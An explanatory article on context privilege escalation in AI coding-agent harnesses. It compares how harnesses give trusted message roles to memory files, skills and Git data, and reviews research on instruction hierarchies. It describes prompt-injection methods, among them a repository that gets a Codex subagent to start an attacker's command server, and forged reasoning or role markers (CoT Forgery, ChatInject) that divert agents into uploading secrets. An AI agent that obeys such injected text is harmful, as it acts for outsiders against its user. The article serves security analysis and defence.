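# Context privilege escalation in AI agent harnesses

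## What are an agent harness, a context and a message role?

Context privilege escalation is a security weakness in AI agents, which are programs that let a language model read files, run commands and search the web on a person's behalf. It occurs when an outsider's text reaches the model under a label that overstates how far the model should trust it, or when an outsider's text stays in use after the task in which the agent picked it up. *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (Li, Cui and colleagues, September 2026) named the weakness. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, August 2026) had already described much of the same problem as "instruction privilege escalation". Both papers are preprints and deal mostly with coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Coding agents are a natural test case because they read a lot of other people's text and can also run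 programs.

The weakness is mostly in the agent harness, which is the code, configuration and execution loop around the model. A language model takes in text and produces text, and cannot open a file or run a test by itself. The harness builds the model's input and carries out the actions specified in the model's output. The context is everything the harness sends to the model in one call, and it is usually far longer than what the user typed.

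### One request through the loop

In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) follows a small request through Codex, the harness he helps build at OpenAI. A user asks the agent to add an architecture diagram to the project's README, the file that introduces the project.

Before sending the user's request to the model, Codex adds a good deal of text to it. This text includes general instructions for the model, which normally come with Codex, and a list of tools the model may ask for, each with a name and a description. The tools include a shell for running commands, a planning tool, web search, and whatever else the user has connected. The messages come next. One explains which folders the shell may write to and when the agent must ask for permission. An optional second message carries extra instructions from the user's settings file, and an optional third collects standing instructions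 from several places. A fourth gives the current folder and the type of shell. The user's sentence about the diagram comes last.

The model returns a tool call, here to run the command that prints the README. Codex runs the command, appends the call and its output to the list, and sends the whole list back, so the model can use the README's text in its next response. This repeats until the model returns a message to the user instead of another tool call. In Bolin's example, the message says that the model has added a diagram of the client/server architecture, and the user replies that the diagram is missing the bike shed. Codex appends this reply and the loop starts again, with all the earlier messages and tool calls still in the list.

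Li and colleagues write the loop in two lines, which in slightly shortened form are:

Tᵢ = M(Cᵢ)

Cᵢ₊₁ = Cᵢ ∪ exec(Tᵢ)

Here Cᵢ is the context in round i, M is the model, and Tᵢ is the set of tool calls that the model picks. The harness executes those calls and forms the next round's context by adding some or all of the results to Cᵢ.

Codex resends the conversation with every call and does not rely on OpenAI's server to remember it, so the model has only its training and the list to work from. If one paragraph in the list came from a stranger's file and the next from the user, the model can tell them apart only by how the harness has presented them. Once a conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces the history with a shorter list, so some of the text in a late round may already have been rewritten.

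### Message roles

The harness divides the context into messages and gives most of them a role, whereas the two-line model treats the context as a single growing text. OpenAI's developer reference defines a role as "the role of the author of a message". Bolin explains that it also indicates how much weight the content should have, and he lists the roles in decreasing order of priority as system, developer, user and assistant. Li and colleagues add tool at the bottom.

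System messages contain the provider's rules. Developer messages come from whoever built the application, and OpenAI describes them as instructions the model should follow regardless of what the user sends. User messages are usually what the person typed. Assistant messages are the model's earlier output, and tool messages contain what came back from a command, a file or a web page. The order of authority among these roles matters because providers train their models to respect it, a rule known as the instruction hierarchy.

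A message can have the user role even if the user didn't write it. In Codex, for example, the message that gives the current folder and the type of shell has the user role, although Codex wrote it. This mismatch is small and harmless. In practice, the "user" role means something closer to "give this the weight of a user's words", and the harness decides which text gets that weight.

The providers' programming interfaces do not all represent roles in the same way, and the treatment of tool results varies most.

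| Interface | The user's request | The model's output | A tool result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Chat Completions | user message | assistant message | tool message |
| OpenAI Responses (used by Codex) | user message | assistant message | separate item of type `function_call_output` |
| Anthropic Messages | ordinary text in a user message | assistant message | `tool_result` block inside a user message |
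| Google generateContent (older) | text under the role "user" | text under the role "model" | `functionResponse` part under the role "user" |
| Google Interactions (current) | `user_input` step | `model_output` step | separate `function_result` step |

The message format in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* is the most likely to mislead a newcomer, because a single message with the role user can contain both a tool's output and a person's words. When a weather tool returns "15 degrees", the harness sends that result to the model in a user message, inside a block whose type marks it as a tool result. Ordinary text can follow the block in the same message, and one of Anthropic's examples ends with a question from the user.

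Google's *Function calling with the Gemini API* describes the same arrangement for the older generateContent interface. In the *Interactions API*, which Google has recommended for all new projects since June 2026, a tool result is instead a separate step in the record. Google still fully supports the older interface, so harnesses may use either.

He et al. give a structured tool result the tool's level of trust, even when a user message carries it. This is sensible because the block's type still separates the result from what the person said. Tool output inside a user message is therefore not in itself an escalation. It becomes one when the text loses its block and appears as ordinary text in a user message or a message with a higher-privilege role. Li et al. also seem to treat tool results as separate from user text, since they count four roles for Anthropic and Google and five for OpenAI,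 and Anthropic's format has four only if tool results count as a role.

### Files and components that feed the context

A harness draws on the conversation and on files and add-ons that somebody set up beforehand. A context source is any file, setting, tool result or piece of environment information from which the harness takes text.

A memory file is a text file that the harness loads automatically. It holds standing instructions or notes, such as how to run a project's tests. Claude Code looks for a memory file named CLAUDE.md, Gemini CLI for GEMINI.md, and Codex for AGENTS.md. A skill is an installable instruction file for a particular kind of task. The harness first loads the skill's name and a short description, then adds the body once the agent selects the skill.

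A tool server is a program that gives the agent extra tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections. The server in Bolin's example supplies weather forecasts. Codex's limits on its own shell do not apply to tools from these servers, which have to enforce their own limits.

A subagent is a second agent that the main agent gives a task. It starts with a fresh context, and a small definition file can supply its system prompt. Configuration files mostly hold settings, but some settings are text for the model. For example, Codex sends the contents of one config.toml field to the model as a developer message, which has more weight than anything the user types into the conversation.

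These sources also differ in how far they reach, which Li and colleagues call their scope. The narrowest scope is the session, meaning one running instance of the agent. For example, the text of a web page that the agent fetches normally disappears from the context when the user restarts the agent. Files in a project's folder have project scope, which means the harness loads them when somebody starts the agent in that project. Files in the user's home directory have the widest scope, because the harness can load them for every project the user works on.

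Claude Code's memory file has both of the longer-lived forms, one per project and one for the user. A line in a project's file affects work on that project, while the same line in the user's file, in the home directory, appears in every later session, including those on unrelated projects. Scope therefore matters to an attacker even when the text's role stays the same.

### Indirect prompt injection and the two attackers

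An agent often has to read text from strangers to do its job. To fix a reported bug, for example, it has to read the report, which may come from anyone with an account on the site. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that an agent is likely to read, such as a web page, search result, downloaded document or issue report, hoping that the model will follow them as part of its task. The attack is indirect because the instructions reach the model through content it reads to carry out the user's request, not through a message from the attacker.

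Roles give providers a partial defense against prompt injection. Injected text should arrive as a tool result, and a model trained on the instruction hierarchy should give it less weight than the user's words. Message-role escalation is the form of context privilege escalation in which text arrives under a more trusted role, so the model no longer gives it the lower weight of a tool result. In ordinary prompt injection, according to He and colleagues, the malicious text stays at its original level and has to influence the model from that level.

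Li and colleagues consider two attackers. One controls content that the agent reads while it works, as in the examples above. The other publishes a component that the agent uses (a skill, plugin, tool server or subagent definition) and waits for somebody to install it, which may not take long. Volunteers publish many of these components through public registries, and popular registries often do little security vetting. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, can search public skill collections fairly autonomously, so the user may not have chosen the component.

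Neither attacker has access to the victim's machine at the start. The user, the company behind the harness and the model provider are all honest, and the operating system is sound and up to date. Each attacker wants either to steer the agent's actions or to take control of the machine it runs on.

These assumptions are reasonable, but they favor an attacker who publishes a component over one who writes a web page. The publisher's victim has already chosen to install the component, and an attacker whose plugin can run its own code may have little need for the model's trust. Li and colleagues say that all of their attacks work for either attacker. If so, those that start with a web page or an issue report are more worrying, because the victim has only asked the agent to read it.

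A downloaded code repository belongs partly to both categories. The agent may come across its README during a task, and the harness may automatically load a memory file from the same repository.

### A request that the user never made

He and colleagues describe an attack that needs little more than such a repository. They ran Codex with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a project under an attacker's control. The project contained a request for the agent to start a server program that would let outsiders run commands on the machine. This was clear from the program's source code.

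In one run, the main agent received the request as ordinary tool output. It inspected the server's code, recognised what the server allowed, and declined to start it.

In the other run, the project's text asked the agent to delegate the job, and the main agent passed it to a subagent. Codex created a new context for the subagent and entered the task there as a user message, as it generally does with delegated work. Nothing in the new context showed that the request came from the attacker's files, and the subagent started the server.

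He and colleagues attribute the reversal to the change of role. That is plausible, but these two runs can't confirm it because the role wasn't the only difference between them. The main agent had read the server's code before it refused, while the subagent went straight to running the script. The request was clearly mislabelled, though, because the subagent received it as a user message asking for the server, which the user had not written.

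## Where does a harness get its context, and who decides the role?

The subagent that started the attacker's server received its task as a user message because Codex gives that role to delegated work. In general, the developers of a harness decide which role text from each source gets, and the person who wrote the text usually has no say. The developers can choose only from the roles that the provider's interface offers. Users can sometimes choose the role themselves, for example with a launch option in Claude Code that appends instructions to the system prompt.

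Li and colleagues sort context sources into four kinds: memory and instruction files, third-party components, configuration, and environment information. The four differ in who can write to them, when the harness reads them and which role the text receives.

### Memory and instruction files

People write most memory files for themselves or their colleagues. In Claude Code, an organization can install one on every employee's machine, a user can keep one in the home directory, and a team can share one through version control. Anyone whose changes get into the shared repository can edit the team's file, so the user may never have met its author. By default, the model also writes notes for each project in Claude Code. Anthropic says that the first 200 lines or 25 KB of the notes' index file, whichever comes first, load at the start of every conversation.

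At launch, Claude Code loads the CLAUDE.md files in the starting folder and in every folder above it. It joins them, broadest first, without letting one replace another. A CLAUDE.md in a subfolder loads later, once the agent reads or edits another file there. A CLAUDE.md can import other files, which can import more, up to four hops away. If a project's CLAUDE.md imports something from outside the starting folder, Claude Code asks the user for approval the first time. Anthropic says this protects users from files that other people commit to a shared project. The approval covers only those outside imports, and the project's own CLAUDE.md loads without it.

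Harnesses differ in when they apply changes made to a memory file during a session. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic, an edit takes effect when the harness condenses the conversation, when the user opens the file through the `/memory` command, or in the next session. Cline reloads its memory files every time it calls the model. Gemini CLI reloads all of the project's memory files whenever the agent saves a memory with the built-in tool.

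Claude Code delivers CLAUDE.md as a user message after the system prompt, and Anthropic warns that the model may not follow it strictly. Other vendors have chosen differently, and a single harness may use more than one role. Codex gives the project's AGENTS.md the user role, but Li and colleagues found that Codex loads a memory summary from the user's home directory as a developer message. OpenClaw puts the files that describe the agent's identity and tools in the system role and its daily notes in the user role.

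### Third-party components

The publisher of a skill, plugin or tool server writes the text that comes with it, and can change that text in an update after the user has installed it. Sarig (2026) points out in *Your Agent Harness Has More Privilege Than Your Agent* that the model reads tool descriptions on every turn and that no log entry records changes to them. Sarig's employer, Pillar Security, sells monitoring for this problem, but the point about updates doesn't depend on its product.

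A skill's name and description load at launch, but its body loads only when the skill is used. Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills* explains that in Claude Code, the body then stays in the context across turns. Similarly, Claude Code lists the names of tool servers' tools at launch and by default loads their full definitions when a task needs them.

Harnesses also pick up changes to skills on disk faster than changes to most memory files. Claude Code, Codex, Qwen Code and OpenClaw all watch their skill folders. In Claude Code, an edited skill takes effect within the current session, although a new top-level skills folder requires a restart. OpenClaw and Hermes Agent also let the agent write its own skills during a task, or find and install them from the internet. Li and colleagues call this a selling feature of both products.

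A skill's description and body can have different roles. In Gemini CLI, the description has the system role and the body arrives as a tool result. He et al. also find a split, but they rank the description above the user's messages and the body equal to them. In both accounts, the short description has more authority than the full instructions, which is odd if users think of the description as a label.

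### Configuration

Users and administrators write most configuration, but several harnesses also read a configuration file from the project's folder, and that file comes with the repository. Most can also edit their own configuration when they run without asking for approval.

Some configuration is text for the model, such as the Codex setting that becomes a developer message. Configuration can also affect the context indirectly, by naming the folders where the harness looks for skills or the tool servers it connects to. A third route is a hook, a command the harness runs at a fixed moment, such as after every file edit. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* gives the example of a hook that reformats edited code and reports back to the model. The report enters the context only if the hook returns it in a particular field.

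Harnesses generally read configuration at launch, so a change usually takes effect in the next session, although some settings apply sooner. Claude Code also restricts what a project's configuration can do. For example, it has a setting that determines whether it loads CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md or both, which it accepts from the user's or an administrator's settings but ignores in a project's settings file. A repository can therefore supply memory files but can't use its settings file to change which kinds Claude Code loads.

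### Environment information

Environment information includes file names, folder names, the current branch and recent commit messages (short notes programmers attach to each set of changes). People normally write this text for other programmers. Anyone who named a file in a downloaded archive or made a recent commit to the project may have written part of the context.

Gemini CLI and Qwen Code add a tree of the current folder's files to the context. Cline adds a file list and the state of the editor. When Claude Code starts in a Git repository, it runs several Git commands and adds the results. According to Li and colleagues, these include the branch, the status of changed files, the user's Git name and the messages of the five most recent commits. Kimi CLI gathers similar data when it starts its built-in subagent for exploring code. Aider uses the computer's language setting, which it reads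 from environment variables.

Most of these products put environment information in the user role, but Claude Code puts its Git data at the end of the system prompt. As a result, a contributor's commit message has a more trusted role than the CLAUDE.md that the project's maintainers wrote as instructions for the agent.

### The context at launch

Suppose someone starts Claude Code in a Git repository and asks it to fix a login error. The project has a CLAUDE.md, and the user has another in the home directory, along with a few skills and a tool server. The table lists the segments of context in the order Anthropic describes, though the exact positions of the automatic notes, skill descriptions and tool names are uncertain. The sizes are Anthropic's illustrative figures in tokens, the units of text that a model processes.

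| Segment | Source | Role | Scope | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions | Anthropic, supplied with Claude Code | system | all projects | 4,200 |
| Folder, operating system and shell | the user's computer | system | session | 280 (including Git data) |
| Branch, file status and recent commits | the project's Git repository | system | project | counted above |
| Personal CLAUDE.md | the user | user | all projects | 320 |
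| Project CLAUDE.md | the team, through version control | user | project | 1,800 |
| Automatic notes | the model, in earlier sessions | user | project | 680 |
| Skill names and descriptions | the skills' authors | user (disputed) | project or all projects | 450 |
| Tool names | the tool server's publisher | not documented | depends on the installation | 120 |
| The request to fix the error | the user | user | session | 45 |

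The first eight segments total 7,850 tokens, about 170 times the length of the request. None of them appears in the terminal while the user is typing. Anthropic's documentation gives the roles of the general instructions, the Git data and the CLAUDE.md files, and Li and colleagues give the roles of the other environment data, the notes and the skill descriptions.

Codex builds a similar context but assigns roles differently. According to Bolin, Codex puts the current folder and shell type in a user message, whereas Claude Code puts them in the system prompt. Both products give the project's standing instructions the user role.

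### After the agent opens a downloaded folder

Now suppose the agent downloads a charting library into a project subfolder called `chart-kit`. The library contains a README, its own CLAUDE.md and a skill. The agent opens the README to learn how to use the library.

The README's text enters the context as a tool result. Claude Code then adds two things the agent did not ask for: the library's CLAUDE.md, which Li and colleagues found in the user role, and the skill's name and description. It adds the skill's body only if the agent or the user invokes the skill. The terminal shows the path of the newly loaded CLAUDE.md, but not its contents.

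A stranger wrote both the README and the CLAUDE.md, but the harness gives them different roles because of their file names. Git's status listing normally includes folders that Git isn't tracking yet, so the folder name `chart-kit` should reach a third role, the system prompt, the next time the user starts Claude Code in the project. This follows from how the status command works, but neither preprint tested it with this example.

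The library's CLAUDE.md can also outlast the README. If the conversation gets too long, Claude Code replaces it with a summary, which drops the exact text of both files. According to Anthropic, Claude Code then re-reads up to five of the files that the agent has read or edited, choosing the most recently modified, so the README may not be among them. Anthropic says the library's CLAUDE.md loads again the next time the agent opens a file in that folder. This can also happen in a later session, so the file has project scope even though it isn't loaded at launch.

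If the library in the example had an AGENTS.md instead of a CLAUDE.md, Claude Code would not load it automatically, because by default it ignores AGENTS.md when the main project has a CLAUDE.md. If the main project had no CLAUDE.md, the library's AGENTS.md would load. Claude Code can read AGENTS.md directly only from version 2.1.277, later than the versions in both preprints (2.1.88 for Li and colleagues, 2.1.210 for He and colleagues).

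The folder's location may matter too. Anthropic says Claude Code automatically discovers skills in the starting folder, in the folders above it up to the repository's root, and in subfolders the agent works in. Li and colleagues report that Claude Code also loaded a skill from an archive the agent had unpacked in the computer's temporary folder, which is outside all of these. Anthropic describes a later version, so the behavior may have changed, or the description may be incomplete.

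Other harnesses would handle the same library differently. Gemini CLI searches subfolders when it starts, so if `chart-kit` contained a GEMINI.md, the next launch could load it before the agent opened anything in the folder. Codex searches upwards from its starting folder and would not find a nested AGENTS.md that way. Cline would add the library's file names to its list.

### The same file in different products

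A project's memory file serves the same purpose in every product, but its assigned role varies. The table gives the roles that Li and colleagues report for nine of the twelve harnesses they examined.

| Harness | Project memory file | Skill descriptions | Environment information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | user | developer | user |
| Claude Code | user | user | system |
| Gemini CLI | system; user if loaded during work | system | user |
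| Qwen Code | system | system or user | user |
| Cline | system | system | user |
| Kimi CLI | system | system, except from one folder | user, in one subagent |
| OpenCode | system or developer | developer | system |
| Pi-mono | system or developer | developer | none listed |
| OpenClaw | system; user for daily notes | system | none listed |

An instruction in AGENTS.md therefore has the same standing as the user's words in Codex and a higher one in Kimi CLI. A team that tests its instructions in one harness can't assume they will have the same weight in another. Sarig's general statement that harnesses put these files in the system prompt is right for several products in the table but wrong for Claude Code and Codex.

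The entries with "or" come from inconsistencies within the preprint. Li and colleagues describe the memory files of OpenCode and Pi-mono as system text in their discussion, but list them as developer text in an appendix. This is probably because their summary uses only four roles and has no developer role, so they may have counted developer text as system text. The difference matters little because both roles outrank the user's. The inconsistency over Qwen Code's skill descriptions matters more because one of the two possible roles is the user's own.

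He et al. examined six of these harnesses. They determined each role from captured requests, session records, source code and tests of the harness rather than from file names. Both they and Li et al. found that project memory files have user-level roles in Claude Code and Codex, and higher roles in Qwen Code, Kimi and OpenCode. These five results are fairly reliable because the two teams worked separately and examined different versions.

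The two teams report different roles for GEMINI.md in Gemini CLI. He and colleagues report the user role. Li and colleagues found that the harness put the file in the system role at launch, but used the user role when it loaded a project's file during work. He and colleagues tested version 0.50.0, and Li and colleagues tested an early build of 0.39.0. Google may have changed the role between those versions, or He and colleagues may have recorded a file that loaded during work. Their preprint doesn't contain enough detail to tell.

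The teams also disagree about skill descriptions in Claude Code. For harnesses in general, He and colleagues place the descriptions of installed skills above the user level. Li and colleagues make an exception for Claude Code, where they report that the descriptions have the user role. Anthropic says when the descriptions load but not in which role. Its account of what happens after Claude Code condenses a conversation is weak evidence for Li and colleagues' report. The system prompt and the project's CLAUDE.md come back, but the list of skill descriptions does not. This would make sense if the list were an ordinary message in the conversation and not part of the system prompt, but Claude Code could also leave the list out when it rebuilds the prompt.

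### Why vendors load so much, and what they leave undocumented

A model starts each session with no memory of the last one. Without a memory file, the user would have to explain in every session how to build the project, which tests to run and where things belong. Anthropic advises users to add to CLAUDE.md when the model repeats a mistake, when they retype a correction from the last session, or when a new colleague would need the same information. A shared file also gives everyone on the team the same conventions. Environment information, such as the branch name and a list of files, similarly saves the model from having to ask the user or make a tool call.

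Every automatically loaded segment takes up space in the context. Anthropic recommends keeping each CLAUDE.md under 200 lines, partly because models follow long files less reliably. Vendors also save space by loading skill bodies, tool definitions and the memory files in subfolders only when they become relevant. This is sensible, but it makes the context harder for a user to check, because a person who inspects everything at launch will miss whatever loads later, when the agent opens a new folder.

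Li and colleagues say that vendors typically don't document the environment information they load. That was too strong for Claude Code, because Anthropic's interactive timeline in May 2026 listed the Git branch, status and recent commits and showed them at the end of the system prompt. The description was the same in July, and it omitted the number of commits included and any mention of the user's Git name. A later written summary from Anthropic lists the memory files, automatic notes, tool names and skill descriptions that load before the user types, but leaves out the Git and environment data.

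The documentation has a larger gap on roles. Anthropic states the role of CLAUDE.md because users ask why the model sometimes ignores it, but it doesn't state the role of the automatic notes or the skill descriptions. Claude Code users can see part of what has loaded. The `/context` command lists the memory files loaded at launch, and a hook can log each instruction file as it loads, with the reason. Neither shows which role the model sees.

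## Do models treat text in a more trusted role differently?

Giving text the wrong role helps an attacker only if the model responds differently to the same words under different roles. Providers train their models to do this, with mixed success.

### Training a model to rank instructions

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) described OpenAI's training method in *The Instruction Hierarchy*. They argued that models of the time often gave text from strangers the same priority as the developer's instructions, as if every program on a computer could run with full control of the machine. Their ranking of roles matched the current one, except that it had no developer role.

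A lower-priority instruction doesn't always conflict with a higher-priority one. If a developer sets up a model as a car salesman and the user asks it to speak Spanish, the model should comply. If the user tells it to ignore its instructions and sell a car for $1, it should disregard the request, or refuse if it can't otherwise continue.

Wallace and colleagues generated training examples of compatible and conflicting instructions. For compatible instructions, they took a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, split it into parts, put the parts in different roles, and trained the model to respond as it would to the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they trained the model to respond as if it had never seen the lower-priority one. They treated every instruction in a web page or tool result as conflicting, so the training rewarded the model for following reasonable requests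 from users but ignoring all requests from tools.

"The Instruction Hierarchy" compared GPT-3.5 Turbo trained on hierarchy examples with a version trained without them. The examples improved resistance to system message extraction by 63%. They also improved resistance by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of the training, including injections through tools other than a web browser. But the model also refused more harmless requests that looked like attacks. Describing the hierarchy in the system message, without the training, worked much less well.

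GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but OpenAI still trains models this way. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5 Mini on a newer set of conflicts, with new attacks generated during training. The model's average score over 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and it reached the top of an internal OpenAI test of prompt injection in agents. That test uses a fixed set of attacks, whereas a real attacker can keep trying new ones.

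He and colleagues argue that models also learn unintentionally, from ordinary training data, to associate the system role with instructions they should follow. In chat logs and records of agents at work, the model nearly always does what the system prompt asks.

Even with a clear order of priority among roles, the model first has to decide whether a piece of text is an instruction, and a role label can't settle that. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) gives the example of an email that an agent reads through a tool, under a system prompt that forbids sharing project details outside the organization. Depending on the context, the same words in the email can be only information or can amount to a request to share the details, which the model should refuse.

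### The orders that OpenAI and Anthropic publish

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, has five levels of authority: root, system, developer, user and guideline. Only the middle three are message roles. Root-level rules are limits that neither developers nor users can override, while guidelines are defaults that either can change. In examples from OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, a user's request to be insulted overrides the default against abuse, but a request for help making a bomb doesn't override the safety rule.

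Text from tools has no authority of its own in this scheme. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier edition, the model ignores untrusted data by default, and when two instructions at the same level are equally explicit, the later one takes precedence. If that rule still holds, an outsider's text that enters the user role partway through a task could override the user's original request.

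Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models names three principals, or parties whose instructions Claude should give weight to: Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and users. Claude should generally trust them in that order, but the order isn't strict. For example, an operator may restrict what Claude does for users but may not turn Claude against them. Claude should treat instructions it finds in a document or tool result as information, which it can consider but doesn't have to obey.

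Both companies' priority orders work only if the role label reflects where the text came from. Wallace and colleagues wrote in 2024 that only the application's developer can supply a system message. This was a fair description of a chatbot, but Claude Code, a coding agent, puts contributors' commit messages in the system prompt. The model has no separate record of who wrote them.

### How well models follow the order

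*IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on 3,538 examples from nine tasks. It first put all the instructions in one user message to measure how well each model could do the task. It then split the instructions across several roles and included a lower-priority instruction that conflicted with the main one. In one task, the system message asked for the verbs in a text and the user message asked for a translation into Spanish. The table gives the average scores for six models. Its last column gives their scores when a tool result contained an unrelated instruction.

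| Model | One message, no conflict | Conflict, average of all tasks | Conflict, instruction injected in a tool result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.9 | 70.0 | 62.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.6 | 44.3 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 85.9 | 30.7 | 39.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92.3 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Mistral Large | 87.5 | 29.4 | 13.5 |
| Qwen-2 72B | 87.6 | 47.8 | 46.0 |

GPT-4o did best, probably because OpenAI had trained it on the hierarchy. Wording also had a large effect, which it shouldn't have if models follow the hierarchy. On the text-generation task, the average score rose from 28.3 to 50.6 when the main instruction was stricter, and fell to 10.4 when only the conflicting instruction was stricter. Stating the priority order in the system message brought no clear improvement.

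*Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported worse results. It combined 100 writing tasks with six pairs of incompatible formatting rules, such as "at least 10 sentences" and "less than 5 sentences". One rule went in the system message and the other in the user message with the task. Each pair was tested in both arrangements, for a total of 1,200 cases. Six models from 2024 followed a rule 74.8% to 90.8% of the time when it was the only one given. When the rules conflicted, the models followed only the system message's rule in 9.6% to 45.8% of cases on average.

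Much of this came from the models' existing biases. For example, all six were more likely to write in lowercase than in capitals, whichever rule had priority. Explicit labels in the text worked better than roles. When Geng and colleagues labeled the rules "Constraint 1" and "Constraint 2" and stated in the user message which one took priority, Llama 70B followed the priority rule 79.7% of the time, compared with 14.2% when only the role indicated priority.

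These models are now old, and newer ones do better on simple conflicts. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored over 99% on tests with two levels, such as attempts to extract the system prompt. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) tests conflicts between system and user messages and between users and tool results. It still found uneven results across state-of-the-art models, so a model that scores well on one kind of conflict may not score well on the other.

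More priority levels also make the task much harder. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026; not the IHEval team) tests models on 853 tasks with up to 12 levels. A typical coding task has 12 style instructions, such as competing rules on indentation, each with a numbered priority tag. The model passes only if its code works and follows the highest-priority rule in every group of competing rules. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 42.7%, followed by GPT-5.4 at 39.4%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 33.2%.

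The scores make the models look worse than they are, because one wrong style choice fails the whole task. GPT-5.4's score on the coding tasks also rose from 15.5% to 60.9% when it used more reasoning. All the conflicting instructions were in one message, so the benchmark tests whether models can follow priority tags in text and doesn't test message roles. Following such tags matters for agents because a harness has far more kinds of sources than roles, and would rely on this skill if it used finer labels. The skill is fragile for now. In a variant where a higher number meant higher priority, adjusting the numbers slightly without reordering them changed whether GPT-5.4 passed or failed in 16.4% of coding tasks.

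### Text that looks as if it came from someone more trusted

Before a model reads the context, software joins the messages into one stream of text, with special markers that show where each role begins and ends. An attacker normally can't add real markers but can choose the words between them. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested whether the markers or the words have more influence on how the model represents the text internally.

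Researchers placed identical passages of ordinary web text under the markers for each of five roles, then trained a simple classifier to predict the role from the model's internal activity. Since the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only from the differences the markers made. On 200 real conversations, it rated text from users as 76% to 88% likely to be user text, even when that text was under tool markers. The rating for "tool" never exceeded 20%. The classifier therefore rated text that sounded like a user much like real user text, whatever its label.

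Ye and colleagues call this role confusion and found that attacks succeeded more often when it was stronger. They made 1,000 attempts to get an agent that was summarizing a web page to upload a file of secrets. They kept the command the same but varied the text around it, which in some versions included a false claim that the user had written the command. The attack worked 2% of the time when the command scored lowest as user text and 70% when it scored highest. Some versions may also have been more persuasive for other reasons, but the pattern also held among those with the false claim.

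A second attack, called CoT Forgery, imitates the model's own reasoning. On a standard set of harmful requests, it succeeded 17% to 52% of the time against the GPT-5 models and over 80% of the time against three other OpenAI models. All of these models had resisted nearly every ordinary attempt. Absurd reasons worked about as well as sensible ones. When another model rewrote the fake reasoning to remove its style but keep its argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%, which is good evidence that the style accounted for most of the attack's success. The measurements of internal activity cover only four models, all much smaller than the largest commercial ones.

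In *ChatInject* (2025), the attacker forges role markers by copying the model's message format into a tool result, so that part of the result looks like a new message from a more trusted role. Combined with a fake conversation of several turns, this raised the average attack success rate from 13.8% to 45.6%. The forged markers helped little against Grok-2, whose format has only weak markers between roles. This suggests that forged markers work because models have learned to respond to real ones.

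In both kinds of imitation, the harness gives the text the right role, but the model in effect treats it as having a different one. Some current products resist these attacks well. When He and colleagues tried CoT Forgery and ChatInject on 13 cases each, neither worked in Claude Code or Codex. In Gemini CLI, CoT Forgery worked in four cases and ChatInject in three.

Text can also gain authority without imitating another speaker. When a command fails, the error message often explains how to fix the problem, and an agent trying to finish its task has a reason to follow the advice. *VATS* (2026) tested error messages with hidden instructions on four models, varying the wording of the messages along seven dimensions. Instructions hidden in error messages were more effective than those hidden in ordinary tool output. Both arrive as tool results, so the role can't explain the difference. *VATS*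 attributes it to errors putting the agent into a mode of correcting mistakes, in which it carries out recovery steps instead of treating the text as data.

### What a wrong label is worth

If a model ignored roles, an attacker would gain nothing from a better one. The gain from a wrong label is the difference between two probabilities:

gain = P(model follows the text in the trusted role) − P(model follows the text in the tool role)

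Hierarchy training makes a model less likely to follow instructions in tool results. It can't make the model much less likely to follow instructions in user messages, because an agent that ignored its user would be useless. So the better the training works, the more difference it should make when a tool result is mislabeled as a user message. GPT-4o mini's zero in IHEval shows the other extreme. If tool results can already divert a model nearly every time, a more trusted label can't increase their influence much.

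To test this, researchers have to keep the text the same and change only its role. *Control Illusion* doesn't quite do this, because the rule in the user message also comes later and closer to the task. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) corrects for this by comparing each conflict between roles with the same conflict inside one user message. Three of its eight models, two of Google's Gemma 4 models and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, followed the system message more often than expected from this comparison. The largest effect was 0.45, on a scale where zero means the role made no difference. Two models showed no effect. Two Llama models and Qwen2.5-7B followed the system message less often than expected, so an attacker targeting those three might do worse with text in the system prompt than with the same text in a user message.

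*Position, Role or Label?* (2026) makes a similar comparison in agents. It puts an operator's instruction either in a real system or developer message or in a user message with a text label naming the operator. When the instruction came last, gpt-oss followed it about 88% of the time as a developer message and 54% to 63% of the time as labelled text in a user message. This strongly supports the idea that a model is more likely to follow text wrongly placed in a trusted role. The case where the developer message comes last resembles a harness that adds an outsider's text as a developer message partway through a task.

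Alibaba's Qwen 3 models mostly followed whichever instruction came later. With these models, an attacker might gain more from placing text late than from placing it in a trusted role. When the operator instruction came first in tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, every model followed it less often as a real system message than as labelled text. This may have little to do with trust, because the message formats also put the tool definitions in the system or developer message, which may have made the instruction harder to pick out. The drop didn't appear in formatting tasks, which had no such tools.

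Ye and colleagues' measurements suggest the opposite of the gpt-oss result. Their classifier scored text as less like system text the later it appeared, and adding system markers made no difference. However, they measured the model's internal activity, while *Position, Role or Label?* measured the models' behavior, which is what matters to an attacker.

Roles have smaller and less predictable effects when instructions don't conflict. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) gave five models the same long list of rules, either in the system prompt or in the user message. Putting the rules in the user message worked better for Claude Haiku, by 6.6 percentage points, and for one Qwen model. It worked worse for Gemini Flash, by 8.7 points, and slightly worse for another Qwen model. Claude Sonnet 5 showed no clear difference. An attacker who moved harmless-looking text from the user role to the system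 role might therefore gain nothing.

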